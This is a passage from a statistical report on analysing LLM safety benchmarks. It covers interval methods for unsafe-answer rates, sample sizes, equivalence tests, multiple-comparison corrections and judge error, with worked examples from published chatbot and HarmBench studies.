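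The last column of the table shows how often each method's interval would contain the true rate if that rate were 1% and the model answered 100 questions (own arithmetic).

| Method | 0 of 100 unsafe | 1 of 20 unsafe | Contains a true rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% to 0% | −4.6% to 14.6% | 63% |
| Wilson | 0% to 3.7% | 0.9% to 23.6% | 92% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 3.6% | 0.1% to 24.9% | 98% |
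| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.03% to 3.6% | 1.2% to 23.8% | 92% |

The normal approximation does so badly because such a model gives no unsafe answers in 37% of benchmark runs, and the interval then has zero width. The other three methods agree closely on the upper limits, so the choice between them matters much less than avoiding the normal approximation.

A published count of zero is often weaker evidence than it looks. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark of advice from language models, a count of 0 out of 65 is consistent with a true rate of up to 5.6%. In *Not the Same Protector* (2026), 0 out of 30 is consistent with a rate of up to 11.4%, and this limit applies only to the scenario tested, because all 30 answers in each cell come from a single scenario. A model would need no failures on 381 independent questions to bring the upper Wilson limit below 1%, and on 3,838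 to bring it below 0.1% (own arithmetic).

### The simulations of Bowyer and colleagues

The normal approximation rests on the central limit theorem (CLT), which states that the average of many independent observations roughly follows a normal curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how well the approximation works on small benchmarks. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they simulated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000. They measured coverage, the share of intervals that contained the true rate.

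Even with 100 questions, 95% intervals based on the central limit theorem covered the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and coverage was worse with fewer questions. Bootstrap intervals also covered the true rate less often than intended. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to the intended coverage at every benchmark size, and Clopper-Pearson intervals were too wide.

A newer simulation, in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), supports this. Across sample sizes of 15 to 100 questions, 95% Wilson intervals contained the true rate 95.3% of the time, compared with 83.7% for intervals from the t distribution and 82.5% for bootstrap intervals. The gap was smaller on data from real evaluations, where the figures were 95.8%, 91.5% and 91.0%.

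Bowyer and colleagues also simulated benchmarks whose questions came in clusters. On small datasets, the clustered standard errors that Miller recommends gave intervals that were too narrow. Only intervals from a Bayesian model that gave each cluster its own success rate had the right coverage at every dataset size. In that model, the number of successes per cluster follows a Beta-Binomial distribution, which is more spread out than an ordinary binomial. Bayesian intervals also did best for the difference between two models, whether or not both models answered the same questions. Intervals based on Fisher's exact test were too wide.

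Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval for a single model, and the Bayesian interval for small comparisons between models. Their main simulations somewhat favour the Bayesian method, because the true rates came from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. When they drew the rates from narrower distributions, the Bayesian intervals were too wide on small datasets, but the problem faded quickly as the number of questions grew.

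This advice conflicts less with Miller's than the paper's title suggests. Bowyer and colleagues accept the CLT for benchmarks with thousands of questions and agree that it is usually sufficient when its assumptions hold. They deliberately give no exact cutoff. They argue that the alternatives are just as easy to use and no worse on large benchmarks, so an evaluator has little reason to risk the CLT on a small one.

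A fixed cutoff on the number of questions would also be misleading because the number of unsafe answers matters too. The least safe and safest models in *CAREBench* both answered 500 questions. The least safe model had an unsafe-response rate of 58%, with a normal interval of 53.7% to 62.3% and a Wilson interval of 53.6% to 62.2%. The safest had a rate of 2%, with a normal interval of 0.8% to 3.2% and a Wilson interval of 1.1% to 3.6% (own arithmetic). The two methods give almost the same interval for the first model but noticeably different ones for the second.

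Coverage doesn't improve steadily as questions are added. At a true rate of 50%, the normal interval's coverage is 95.1% with 17 questions but 91.9% with 40 (own calculation). Brown, Cai and DasGupta (*Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, 2001) called this behaviour "chaotic" and warned that textbook rules for when the normal interval is safe can't be trusted. For small samples they recommend Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one with the Jeffreys prior, which gives rates near 0 and 1 more weight than the uniform prior does.

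### How many questions does a comparison need?

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. Evaluators usually aim for 80%. A gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. The measured gap varies around the true gap, so for the measured gap to pass that threshold 80% of the time, the true gap must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) uses this multiplier to report the smallest effect each of its tests could reliably have detected.

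For two models that answer separate questions, with true rates p₁ and p₂, the number of questions per model is therefore

n = 2.80² × [p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

For rates of 5% and 15%, the bracket is 0.0475 + 0.1275 = 0.175 and the squared gap is 0.01, so detecting the difference requires an n of 7.85 × 17.5, or about 137. For 5% and 10%, n is about 430. The table gives other cases (own arithmetic).

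| True rates | Questions per model |
|---|---|
| 1% and 2% | 2,315 |
| 5% and 10% | 432 |
| 5% and 15% | 137 |
| 10% and 20% | 196 |
| 40% and 50% | 385 |

Halving the gap between two rates roughly triples or quadruples the number of questions needed. Rare failures require especially many questions, because even a doubling from 1% to 2% is a gap of only one percentage point. The formula uses the normal approximation, so it slightly underestimates the number needed when counts are small. With Fisher's exact test, detecting a difference between 5% and 15% takes about 160 questions per model.

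Pairing usually lowers the requirement. If both models answer the same questions, the bracket in the formula becomes d − (p₁ − p₂)², where d is the share of discordant questions. For rates of 5% and 15%, d depends on how far the failures overlap:

- If the models' failures are unrelated, d is 18.5% and the study still needs 137 questions.
- If their scores have a correlation of 0.3, similar to the chatbots in HealthAdvice, it needs about 101.
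- If the worse model fails on every question that the better one fails, d is 10% and the formula gives 71.

The last figure, 71 questions, is too low in practice. Only about 7 of the 71 would be discordant, and the exact version of McNemar's test needs at least 6 discordant questions, all in the same direction, to reach significance. An evaluator would need 78 questions to have an 80% chance of getting those 6. An evaluator with no earlier results for estimating d should plan for the unpaired number.

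If the questions are clustered, the evaluator has to multiply all these figures by the design effect.

### Three studies that found no difference

Three studies from 2026 compared the same five chatbot products on health questions and found no significant difference in safety. They share an author, Zhaole Gong, and all three used Cochran's Q, which accounts for the chatbots answering the same questions.

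| Unsafe answers | Hand, foot and mouth disease | Bacterial vaginosis | Mouth ulcers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 20 | 61 | 30 |
| ChatGPT | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Copilot | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Gemini | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| Doubao | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Q | 1.667 | 2.596 | 2.957 |
| p-value | 0.797 | 0.627 | 0.565 |

The smallest study, *Evaluation of generative AI-driven chatbots as sources of consumer health information* (Gong, Na and colleagues, 2026), used 20 questions about hand, foot and mouth disease, a common childhood infection. The unsafe-response rates ranged from 5% to 15%. By the formula above, detecting a true difference of that size between two chatbots would take at least 70 questions and probably more than 100.

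The study's 20 questions provide even less information than their number suggests. The published Q of 1.667 is possible only if the ten unsafe answers fell on four or five of the questions (own arithmetic). All five chatbots answered the other 15 or 16 safely, so those questions could not distinguish between them. ChatGPT failed one question and Doubao failed three. The exact McNemar p-value for this pair is 0.5 if Doubao also failed the question that ChatGPT failed, and 0.625 if it did not.

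A Bayesian comparison of the same two counts, with uniform priors and ignoring the pairing, gives an 83% probability that Doubao's true rate is higher than ChatGPT's (own arithmetic). This looks quite different from the p-value but doesn't contradict it. The data lean towards Doubao being less safe, but the evidence is weak. The 83% is too high, because the two chatbots were chosen as the best and worst of five after the results were known.

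*A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots* (Miao, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the bacterial vaginosis study, is three times as large, but its estimates are still imprecise. ChatGPT's rate was 6.6% (Wilson interval 2.6% to 15.7%) and Doubao's was 14.8% (8.0% to 25.7%). The 95% interval for the gap runs from about −3 to 20 points, so Doubao could be slightly safer than ChatGPT or much less safe. That interval ignores pairing, but this hardly matters here because the chatbots rarely failed on the same questions. Detecting a true gap of 8 points between these two rates would take about 220 questions (own arithmetic).

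The same 305 answers differed clearly in accuracy, which five specialists graded from 1 to 5 (p < 0.001). Every answer received an accuracy grade, but only 31 were unsafe. The rarity of unsafe answers therefore partly explains why the safety difference was not significant.

*Safety, accuracy, information quality, readability, and supportive communication of LLM-based chatbots* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots on questions about aphthous stomatitis, or recurrent mouth ulcers. After the main analysis, reviewers graded the 16 unsafe answers by severity. Leaving out the five minor ones reduced the p-value from 0.565 to 0.078. The published statistics fit only one set of remaining counts: 4 for DeepSeek, 4 for Doubao, 3 for Gemini and none for ChatGPT or Copilot (own arithmetic). The evidence for a difference became stronger because four of the five minor failures had come from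 ChatGPT and Copilot, which already had the fewest failures.

In another check, Wang and colleagues changed one answer from unsafe to safe, because some guidelines advise seeing a specialist about a persistent ulcer after three weeks instead of two. The p-value rose to 0.753. Decisions about at most five of 150 answers therefore moved the p-value between 0.078 and 0.753. The result of 0.078 is a good reason to run a larger study with severity defined in advance, but it is weaker evidence than the main analysis because the reviewers graded severity after the safety results were in and knew which chatbot had written each answer.

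ChatGPT had the fewest unsafe answers in all three studies, tying with Copilot in one, and either Doubao or DeepSeek had the most. Pooling the 111 questions gives a Q of 5.78 and a p-value of 0.22 (own arithmetic). Even the pooled data are too limited to confirm this order, and pooling ignores changes to the products between April and July. All three teams state that their results do not show that the chatbots are equally safe.

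### Equivalence and non-inferiority tests

Showing that two models are about equally safe requires a different test. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which examines claims that compressed models perform almost as well as the originals, points out that a small enough evaluation can't detect any difference. If a non-significant result counted as proof of equality, equality would be easiest to prove with the weakest studies.

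An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that two rates are similar. Before seeing the data, the evaluator chooses a margin m, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least m in either direction. The usual method, two one-sided tests (TOST), tests each direction at the 5% level, and the evaluator concludes that the rates are equivalent only if both tests reject. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −m and m. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves 5% at its own end.

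A non-inferiority test checks only one of the two directions. It suits a developer who wants to show that an update is at most m less safe than the old version and doesn't need to rule out an improvement.

Suppose the old and new versions of a chatbot answer the same 500 questions, and the developer has fixed a margin of 3 points. The old version gives 25 unsafe answers (5.0%) and the new one 28 (5.6%). On 13 questions only the new version is unsafe, and on 10 only the old one is. The difference is 3/500, or 0.6 points. With b = 13 and c = 10, its standard error is

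√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(23 − 0.018)/500 = 0.96 points.

The 90% interval is 0.6 ± 1.645 × 0.96, or −1.0 to 2.2 points. It lies within the developer's margin of ±3 points, so the versions count as equivalent and the update as non-inferior. Both claims would fail with a margin of 2 points, because the upper limit is 2.2. A developer who chose the margin after seeing this interval could always pick one wide enough to support both claims.

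*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* reports the smallest margin each of its results would have passed, but calls these margins exclusion bounds and doesn't claim equivalence. When a bound is wider than any margin an evaluator could defend, it treats the result as inconclusive.

With enough questions, a difference can be both statistically significant and within the margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, tested whether each model's accuracy in the two languages differed by less than a margin of 10 points. All 12 models that scored well enough to compare passed. McNemar's test on 900 matched puzzles also found significant differences for four of them, but none of these differences was larger than 4.8 points.

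None of the three health studies could have passed such a test with a reasonable margin. Gemini and Copilot each gave 2 unsafe answers to the 20 questions about hand, foot and mouth disease, so the measured difference is zero, but an unpaired 90% interval for it runs from about −16 to 16 points. If two chatbots both had a true rate of 10%, showing equivalence within 3 points at 80% power would take about 1,700 separate questions for each. Showing non-inferiority would take about 1,240 each (own arithmetic).

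A non-inferiority margin that is reasonable for one benchmark can be far too wide for another. Three percentage points is a modest change for a model with an unsafe-response rate of 30%, but for a model with a rate of 1%, that margin would allow an update that gives four times as many unsafe answers to pass. For rare and serious harms, the margin has to be a fraction of the existing rate, which requires many more questions. At a true rate of 1%, testing for non-inferiority takes about 4,900 questions per version with a margin of half a percentage point, and about 30,600 with a margin of a fifth of a point (own arithmetic).

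## What happens to p-values across many categories and platforms?

The power calculations above apply to a single comparison planned in advance, but a safety benchmark usually allows hundreds. With 20 models there are 20 × 19/2 = 190 pairs, and comparing every pair in each of 10 harm categories takes 1,900 tests. Even if no two models differed, about 95 of those tests would be significant at the 5% threshold.

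At least one false positive becomes likely with far fewer tests. For m independent tests, the chance is 1 − 0.95^m, which *Multiple Hypotheses Testing Procedures in Clinical Trials and Genomic Studies* puts at 40% for 10 tests and 99.4% for 100. Comparisons that share a model are not independent, which lowers the chance somewhat. For the six pairs among four models, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives 26% under independence and about 19% in a simulation. The average number of false positives stays the same, but they cluster because a model with an unlucky set of answers looks worse than several others at once.

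### Families and error rates

A family of tests is the set over which the analyst controls an error rate. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in the family. A European guideline on drug trials, *multiplicity issues in clinical trials* (2024), calls for control of this rate "in the strong sense", meaning that the limit on the rate must hold whichever null hypotheses are true.

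Running one overall test and then comparing pairs without correction doesn't control false positives. Suppose one of 20 models is far worse than the rest, which are all equally safe. The overall test will almost certainly be significant. If the analyst then tests the 171 pairs among the other 19 models at the 0.05 level, about nine will be false positives.

The false discovery rate is a looser standard. It is the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant, so controlling it allows a few errors in a long list of findings.

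### Three corrections on one table

*A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* compares three versions of Mistral-Large on HarmBench's harmful requests. "Helpful" had no safety training, "Virtuous" (labelled "VA") was trained using principles based on virtue ethics, and "Subordinate" was trained to defer to humans. Comparing each pair of versions in six categories gives 18 tests, which the paper marks as uncorrected. Nine have p-values below 0.05. The table lists these nine in order, with the threshold each must meet under three corrections. The thresholds were calculated for this report, and the p-values in rows 4 to 6 were recalculated from the counts because the paper rounds them to three decimals.

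| Rank | Category and versions | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cybercrime, Helpful and Virtuous | 0.00013 | 0.0028 | 0.0028 | 0.0028 |
| 2 | Chemical/biological, Helpful and Virtuous | 0.00062 | 0.0028 | 0.0029 | 0.0056 |
| 3 | Chemical/biological, Helpful and Subordinate | 0.00062 | 0.0028 | 0.0031 | 0.0083 |
| 4 | Misinformation, Helpful and Virtuous | 0.0014 | 0.0028 | 0.0033 | 0.011 |
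| 5 | Misinformation, Helpful and Subordinate | 0.0014 | 0.0028 | 0.0036 | 0.014 |
| 6 | Cybercrime, Virtuous and Subordinate | 0.0026 | 0.0028 | 0.0038 | 0.017 |
| 7 | Illegal, Helpful and Virtuous | 0.033 | 0.0028 | 0.0042 | 0.019 |
| 8 | Miscellaneous, Helpful and Virtuous | 0.048 | 0.0028 | 0.0045 | 0.022 |
| 9 | Miscellaneous, Helpful and Subordinate | 0.048 | 0.0028 | 0.0050 | 0.025 |

The **Bonferroni correction** divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.05/18 = 0.0028. This keeps the chance of at least one false positive at or below 5%, because that chance can't exceed the sum of the chances in the separate tests. Six results remain significant, the sixth only narrowly. The paper prints its p-value as 0.003, which would miss the threshold, but the underlying counts (9 of 67 requests for Virtuous and 24 of 67 for Subordinate) give 0.0026, which passes. When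 correcting published p-values, it's therefore worth recalculating the close ones from the counts.

**Holm's method** compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/18, the next smallest with 0.05/17, then 0.05/16, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. That result and all those after it are non-significant. The thresholds can increase because, if the first rejection was correct, at most 17 null hypotheses can still be true. If it was wrong, the family already contains a false positive, and a second one doesn't raise the family-wise error rate. Holm's method therefore gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never finds fewer differences. Here it keeps the same six, and it would keep the cybercrime result even if that p-value were 0.003.

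**Benjamini-Hochberg** controls the false discovery rate. The analyst compares the p-value at rank i with 0.05 × i/18, finds the lowest row in the table that passes, and declares that result and everything above it significant. Row 6 is the last to pass, with a threshold of 0.0167. The logic is that 18 tests at that threshold produce at most 0.3 false positives on average, which is 5% of the six significant results.

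A result can be significant under the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure even if its p-value misses its own threshold. If two tests give p-values of 0.040 and 0.045, the smaller one misses its threshold of 0.025, but the larger one meets its threshold of 0.05, so both results count as significant. Neither would be significant under the Holm procedure.

Many papers report adjusted p-values, which readers can compare directly with 0.05. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), a study of language models' preferences, gives the Benjamini-Hochberg formula, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, divides the result by the p-value's rank, and takes the smallest result at that rank or any later one. The cybercrime comparison in row 6 has an adjusted p-value of 0.008 by this method, 0.034 by Holm and 0.047 by Bonferroni (own arithmetic).

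### How the choice of family changes the verdict

All three corrections leave the same six of the 18 category tests significant, but their results differ if the family is larger. The paper reports 114 pairwise tests for the Mistral-Large versions, including other evaluations and the overall rows. If all 114 form one family, the Bonferroni threshold falls to 0.00044, and only one of the six category results remains significant. Three remain significant under Holm. All six remain significant under Benjamini-Hochberg, because its threshold rises with the number of significant results, and 69 of the 114 tests are significant (own arithmetic).

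Researchers define families of tests differently. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which tries to make models agree with users less readily, treats all 166 of its tests as one family. After Benjamini-Hochberg correction, 77 remain significant, and about four of those might be false positives, though the method can't identify which. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) groups tests by the claim they support. The 16 tests behind its main claims form one family, with seven significant results before Holm correction and six after. *Incoherent Values?* corrects separately within each model.

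*When to Adjust for Multiple Testing* reviews objections to the idea of a family, meaning a set of tests that are corrected together. Nobody would correct for every test in a paper, including those that check whether the groups were similar at the start, and it is unclear whether someone reusing public data should correct for earlier researchers' tests. A strict rule could also encourage researchers to split one project into several papers, each with fewer tests to correct for.

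Grouping tests by claim seems the most defensible choice. An evaluator who claims that Subordinate is less safe than Virtuous in at least one of the six categories has six chances to be wrong, and should correct for six tests. Someone who searches the whole table for any difference should correct for 18. The evaluator has to choose the grouping before seeing the p-values, because otherwise they could pick whichever one gives the result they prefer.

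### When the tests are correlated

Bonferroni and Holm corrections control the family-wise error rate however the tests are correlated, but they are stricter than necessary when the correlation is positive. If 18 tests were identical, a Bonferroni correction would reduce the false-alarm rate to 0.28%.

The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee holds when tests are independent or positively dependent in a certain way, which roughly means that a low p-value in one test doesn't make low p-values in the others less likely. Comparisons between pairs of models may not meet this condition. For example, suppose Subordinate is truly worse than Virtuous and a third model is truly better. If Virtuous happens to do well on a set of requests, its gap to Subordinate widens, but its gap to the third model narrows. A stricter version by Benjamini and Yekutieli works under any dependence. It divides every threshold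 by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/18, or about 3.5, and the same six HarmBench results remain significant (own arithmetic).

Some methods estimate the correlation between tests from the data. The max-T method resamples the data thousands of times under the null hypothesis, records the largest test statistic each time, and compares every observed statistic with that distribution. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* tested a bootstrap version that builds sets of confidence intervals. On small datasets, this version handled binary and graded scores poorly and did no better than Šidák's correction, which is slightly more lenient than Bonferroni. It did better with around 200 questions. The paper recommends Šidák for intervals based on fewer than 100 questions.

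These corrections don't account for pairing. All three Mistral versions answered the same requests, but the chi-square and Fisher tests behind the 18 p-values treat their responses as independent samples. For row 6, the paired p-value depends on how many cybercrime requests both Subordinate and Virtuous complied with. McNemar's test gives 0.0001 if Subordinate complied with all nine requests that Virtuous complied with, and 0.009 if it complied with none of them (own arithmetic). The second value would not be significant after a Bonferroni or Holm correction. The published rates don't show where in this range the true value lies.

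### Twenty models and no significant pair

*Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) tested 20 commercial models in ten domains, including self-harm, misinformation and privacy. Each domain had 25 prompts, and Contreras later dropped 24 of the 250 because the automated judge had scored them inconsistently. The average share of safe answers ranged from 86.2% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 52.4% for Command R.

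With about 23 prompts per domain, testing all 1,900 combinations would have detected only very large differences. At the Bonferroni threshold of 0.000026, a model with no unsafe answers in a domain would differ significantly only from models with at least 13 unsafe answers out of 23 (own arithmetic). Contreras instead used one score per model per domain as the unit of analysis, so each model had ten observations.

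Contreras first ran an analysis of variance, which compares the variation between the models' averages with the variation among each model's ten scores. The ratio of the two, F, is about 1 if the models don't differ. It was 1.68 (p = 0.04). Contreras then used Tukey's test to check which pairs of models differed, but no pair differed significantly.

Tukey's test controls the family-wise error rate for all pairs of groups at once. It compares each gap with the largest gap that would be expected among the same number of identical groups, so it is the formula-based counterpart of simulating the gap between the best and worst of 20 characters. Two averages differ significantly if the gap between them exceeds

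q × √(variance within groups / observations per group),

where q is about 5.1 for 20 groups at the 5% level. Contreras's published standard deviations put this threshold at about 41 percentage points, and the largest gap between two models was 34 (own arithmetic).

Contreras attributes the lack of significant pairs to the small number of scores per model, but the analysis also ignored the fact that every model faced the same ten domains. Average scores ranged from 95.7% for misinformation to 24.3% for privacy and impersonation, and the analysis of variance counted these differences between domains as noise within each model. Subtracting each domain's average first, which extends the idea of a paired test to more than two groups, raises F to about 6.4, lowers the Tukey threshold to about 21 points, and makes about 30 of the 190 pairs significant (own arithmetic). These figures are rough because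 scores vary far more between models in some domains than in others. Still, ignoring the shared domains did more to hide the differences between models than correcting for 190 comparisons did.

The domains differed clearly (F = 37.37, p < 0.001). Contreras writes that the privacy and impersonation domain was not significantly worse than professional advice or sexually explicit content. This doesn't fit the published figures, which imply that any gap above about 16 points is significant, since the two gaps are 30 and 36 points (own arithmetic).

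### When a program invents the hypotheses

Unlike a fixed table, an automated audit often has no known number of tests, because a language model proposes patterns in another model's behaviour, checks them and proposes more. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five existing approaches to finding such patterns, such as asking the model about itself or having an agent keep a research log. None used a statistical test, and between 40% and nearly 100% of the patterns they reported were false discoveries.

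Their first remedy splits the budget of questions in half. The program uses the first half to look for patterns and the second half to test each pattern on new questions. It converts each p-value to an e-value, a measure of evidence against the null hypothesis that averages at most 1 if the null is true. One conversion is E = 0.5/√p, so a p-value of 0.0001 becomes an e-value of 50.

The program then ranks the e-values from largest to smallest. For a target false discovery rate of α and a maximum of K hypotheses, it finds the largest k for which

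k × (the kth largest e-value) / K ≥ 1/α,

and reports the top k patterns. This procedure, eBH, is the counterpart of Benjamini-Hochberg for e-values, and its guarantee holds under any dependence between the tests. That matters here because the program may propose many overlapping patterns.

The guarantee makes true patterns harder to detect. With K = 20, α = 0.1 and the conversion above, a single pattern needs an e-value of 200, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.000006. Bonferroni would require only 0.005 (own arithmetic). Madras and colleagues use a more powerful version, which brought the false discovery rate down to around the 10% target, although it exceeded the target on some tasks. It also found 36% fewer true patterns on average.

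The paper's own method, DISCO, recovers some of that loss. It tests hypotheses in rounds and accumulates evidence by multiplying the e-values from successive rounds. The final step uses the number of hypotheses actually tested instead of a maximum fixed in advance. That would normally break the guarantee, because the results could influence how many hypotheses the program tries. DISCO therefore gives the part of the program that chooses hypotheses only a coarse summary of the evidence so far, and it stops testing a hypothesis once the evidence is strong enough or a set number of rounds has passed. DISCO found more true patterns than the comparable methods that also kept the false discovery rate within 10%.

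No list of a model's true behaviours exists, so Madras and colleagues estimated the false discovery rate by retesting each reported pattern on 100 new questions. The patterns concerned harmless behaviour, such as whether recipes are longer in French than in English and what colour of cat an image model draws. How well DISCO finds rare unsafe behaviour is still unknown.

### Significant in one category but not in another

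Subordinate complied with significantly more cybercrime requests than Virtuous (p = 0.003), but the difference for illegal activities was not significant (p = 0.062). These p-values don't show that the choice of training matters more for cybercrime, because neither test compares the two categories.

An interaction test does. For each category, the analyst takes the natural logarithm of the odds ratio and its standard error, which is the square root of 1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d for the four counts in the table. The test statistic is

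z = (ln OR₁ − ln OR₂) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²).

| | Virtuous | Subordinate | Odds ratio | ln OR | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime | 9 of 67 | 24 of 67 | 3.6 | 1.28 | 0.44 |
| Illegal | 1 of 65 | 7 of 65 | 7.7 | 2.04 | 1.08 |

The log odds ratios differ by 0.76, with a standard error of 1.17, so z is 0.65 and the p-value is 0.51 (own arithmetic). There is no evidence that the effect differs between the categories. The odds ratio is larger in the non-significant category, where the p-value is higher because it is based on only eight compliant answers.

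The result of an interaction test can depend on the scale. In percentage points, the gap is larger for cybercrime (22 points versus 9), and the interaction test gives a p-value of 0.11 (own arithmetic). The analyst should choose the scale in advance. Percentage points are usually closer to what a user experiences.

### Choices made after seeing the results

Evaluators often pick the worst category and test whether it is worse than the rest. They are then using the same data to choose the hypothesis and to test it. Suppose a model has a true unsafe-response rate of 20% in each of ten categories, with 50 questions in each. The worst category will have a measured rate of about 29% on average, and its difference from the other nine will be significant in an ordinary chi-square test about one time in five (own arithmetic). On new questions, that category's rate would average 20%.

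The cleanest solution is to choose the category using one set of questions and test it on another, as Madras and colleagues do with behaviours. If there are too few questions to split, the analyst can correct for all ten categories, or simulate how bad the worst of the ten would look if they all had the same underlying unsafe-response rate.

Regrouping the data after seeing the results causes the same problem. In the HarmBench table, an analyst might notice that Subordinate did worse than Virtuous on cybercrime and illegal activities, merge the two categories into "law-breaking", and test the difference. Subordinate gave 31 compliant answers and Virtuous gave 10, out of 132 each, for a p-value of 0.0004. On the other four categories combined, the versions are almost identical, with 31 and 32 compliant answers out of 168 each. But six categories can form 63 different groups, and the analyst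 picked this one because the difference was striking. Multiplying the p-value by 63 gives 0.023, which is still below 0.05 but is much weaker evidence than 0.0004 (own arithmetic).

Other choices are harder to count, such as moving the line between safe and unsafe grades, dropping a group of questions, comparing characters by age instead of gender, or leaving out minor failures, as the mouth-ulcer study's follow-up analysis did. Adding questions until a result becomes significant, the practice named in the title of *A Tutorial on Hunting Statistical Significance by Chasing N*, also inflates false positives. An evaluator who tests after every 100 questions, up to 500, will find a significant difference between two equally safe models about 14% of the time (own arithmetic). Writing a fixed plan before collecting data prevents these problems, and an honest account of what the evaluator tried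 at least lets readers judge the results.

### Small gaps with tiny p-values

The categories with the smallest p-values do not necessarily have the most serious differences. Suppose two models each answer 10,000 separate fraud questions, with unsafe-response rates of 4% and 5%, and 40 separate self-harm questions, with rates of 10% and 25%. The p-value is 0.0006 for fraud and 0.08 for self-harm (own arithmetic). A Bonferroni correction would keep the fraud result and drop the self-harm result, although the self-harm gap is 15 times as large. The self-harm gap may be partly luck, since its 95% interval runs from about −1 to 31 points, but it deserves a follow-up more than the one-point fraud gap. Tables of many tests should therefore show each difference and its interval alongside the p-value.

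### Partial pooling

Corrections for multiple comparisons require stronger evidence but leave the estimates unchanged. In *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009) propose adjusting the estimates instead, using multilevel models. These models treat the groups' true rates as draws from a common distribution and estimate its spread from the data. They then move each group's estimate towards the average, which is called partial pooling, and move it further when chance could explain most of the variation between groups.

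With equally precise estimates, a simple version is

pooled estimate = overall average + (1 − 1/F) × (group average − overall average),

because 1/F estimates the share of the variation between groups that is due to chance. For Contreras's 20 models, F is 6.4 once the analysis accounts for the domains. Each model therefore keeps about 84% of its distance from the overall average of 73%. Command R's score rises from 52.4% to about 56%, Claude Haiku 3.5's falls from 86.2% to about 84%, and the gap shrinks from 34 to about 29 points. With the published F of 1.68, the gap would shrink to about 14 points (own arithmetic).

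Partial pooling suits safety tables well because it directly addresses the exaggerated rate of the worst group. But if one category is truly exceptional, such as a weapons topic that the safety training missed, pooling will pull its estimate towards those of the harmless categories, especially if the category has few questions. Partial pooling also doesn't guarantee any particular family-wise error rate.

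The pooling must apply to the quantities being compared. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) explains that each parameter of interest must come from the common distribution. *Generics in science communication* (2026), which compares how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret scientific claims, skips corrections partly because its model has random effects for participants and for the conclusions they read. Those effects stabilize the estimates for individual participants and conclusions, but they don't pull the differences between the three groups towards zero. A safety study with random effects for questions would still need to correct its comparisons between models, unless it pooled the models too.

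### When a missed hazard costs more than a false alarm

Every correction makes real differences harder to find. Suppose a developer compares an update with the old version of a model in 50 categories, with 100 separate questions per version in each. The true unsafe-response rate has risen from 5% to 15% in five categories and is still 5% in the other 45. Without correction, the developer would detect about three of the five increases and get about two false alarms to recheck. With Bonferroni, the developer would detect about one increase and almost never get a false alarm (own arithmetic).

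Drug regulators face the same choice with side effects. In *Regulatory issues with multiplicity*, a set of slides on European rules for drug trials, Benda (2017) calls adjustment "counterproductive" when the tests are used to flag potential risks. The aim there is to show that a drug does no harm, and adjustment makes harm harder to detect.

A developer who wants to report that an update made nothing worse can exploit correction by adding more categories, correcting for all of them and announcing that no difference was significant. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought* similarly notes that correcting its control tests only makes positive findings harder to declare. Showing that an update is no less safe requires a non-inferiority test.

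This argument applies to screening, where each flag leads to another check, but not to publishing uncorrected flags as findings. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), a study of bias in language models, corrects the word-level tests within each comparison but not across its nine domains, its models or its measures. It therefore describes the patterns across domains without claiming that they are established. For future studies, it recommends hierarchical control of the false discovery rate, which organises the tests in levels. For example, a study could first test whether each domain shows any difference, then look for specific differences only in the domains that do.

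A safety team can limit false alarms without losing much power to detect real increases by testing in two stages. It first screens all 50 categories without correction, then uses new questions to retest the five or so it flagged, correcting only for those retests. If each retest uses 300 new questions per version, it would detect a rise in the unsafe-response rate from 5% to 15% about 95% of the time, with a Bonferroni correction for five tests (own arithmetic).

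## Can errors in scoring or setup produce a significant difference?

Errors in scoring or setup can produce a significant difference, because every test so far treats the unsafe labels as correct and the test conditions as fair to both models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes sampling variation, which a significance test accounts for, from systematic mismeasurement, which it can't detect. Evaluators want to know whether an answer breaks a safety policy, and the judge's label is often a poor measure of that.

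### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A judge can miss unsafe answers or flag safe ones. Its sensitivity is the share of truly unsafe answers that it labels unsafe, and its specificity is the share of truly safe answers that it labels safe. If θ is the true unsafe-response rate, the rate p that the judge reports is the sum of the failures it catches and the safe answers it wrongly flags:

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

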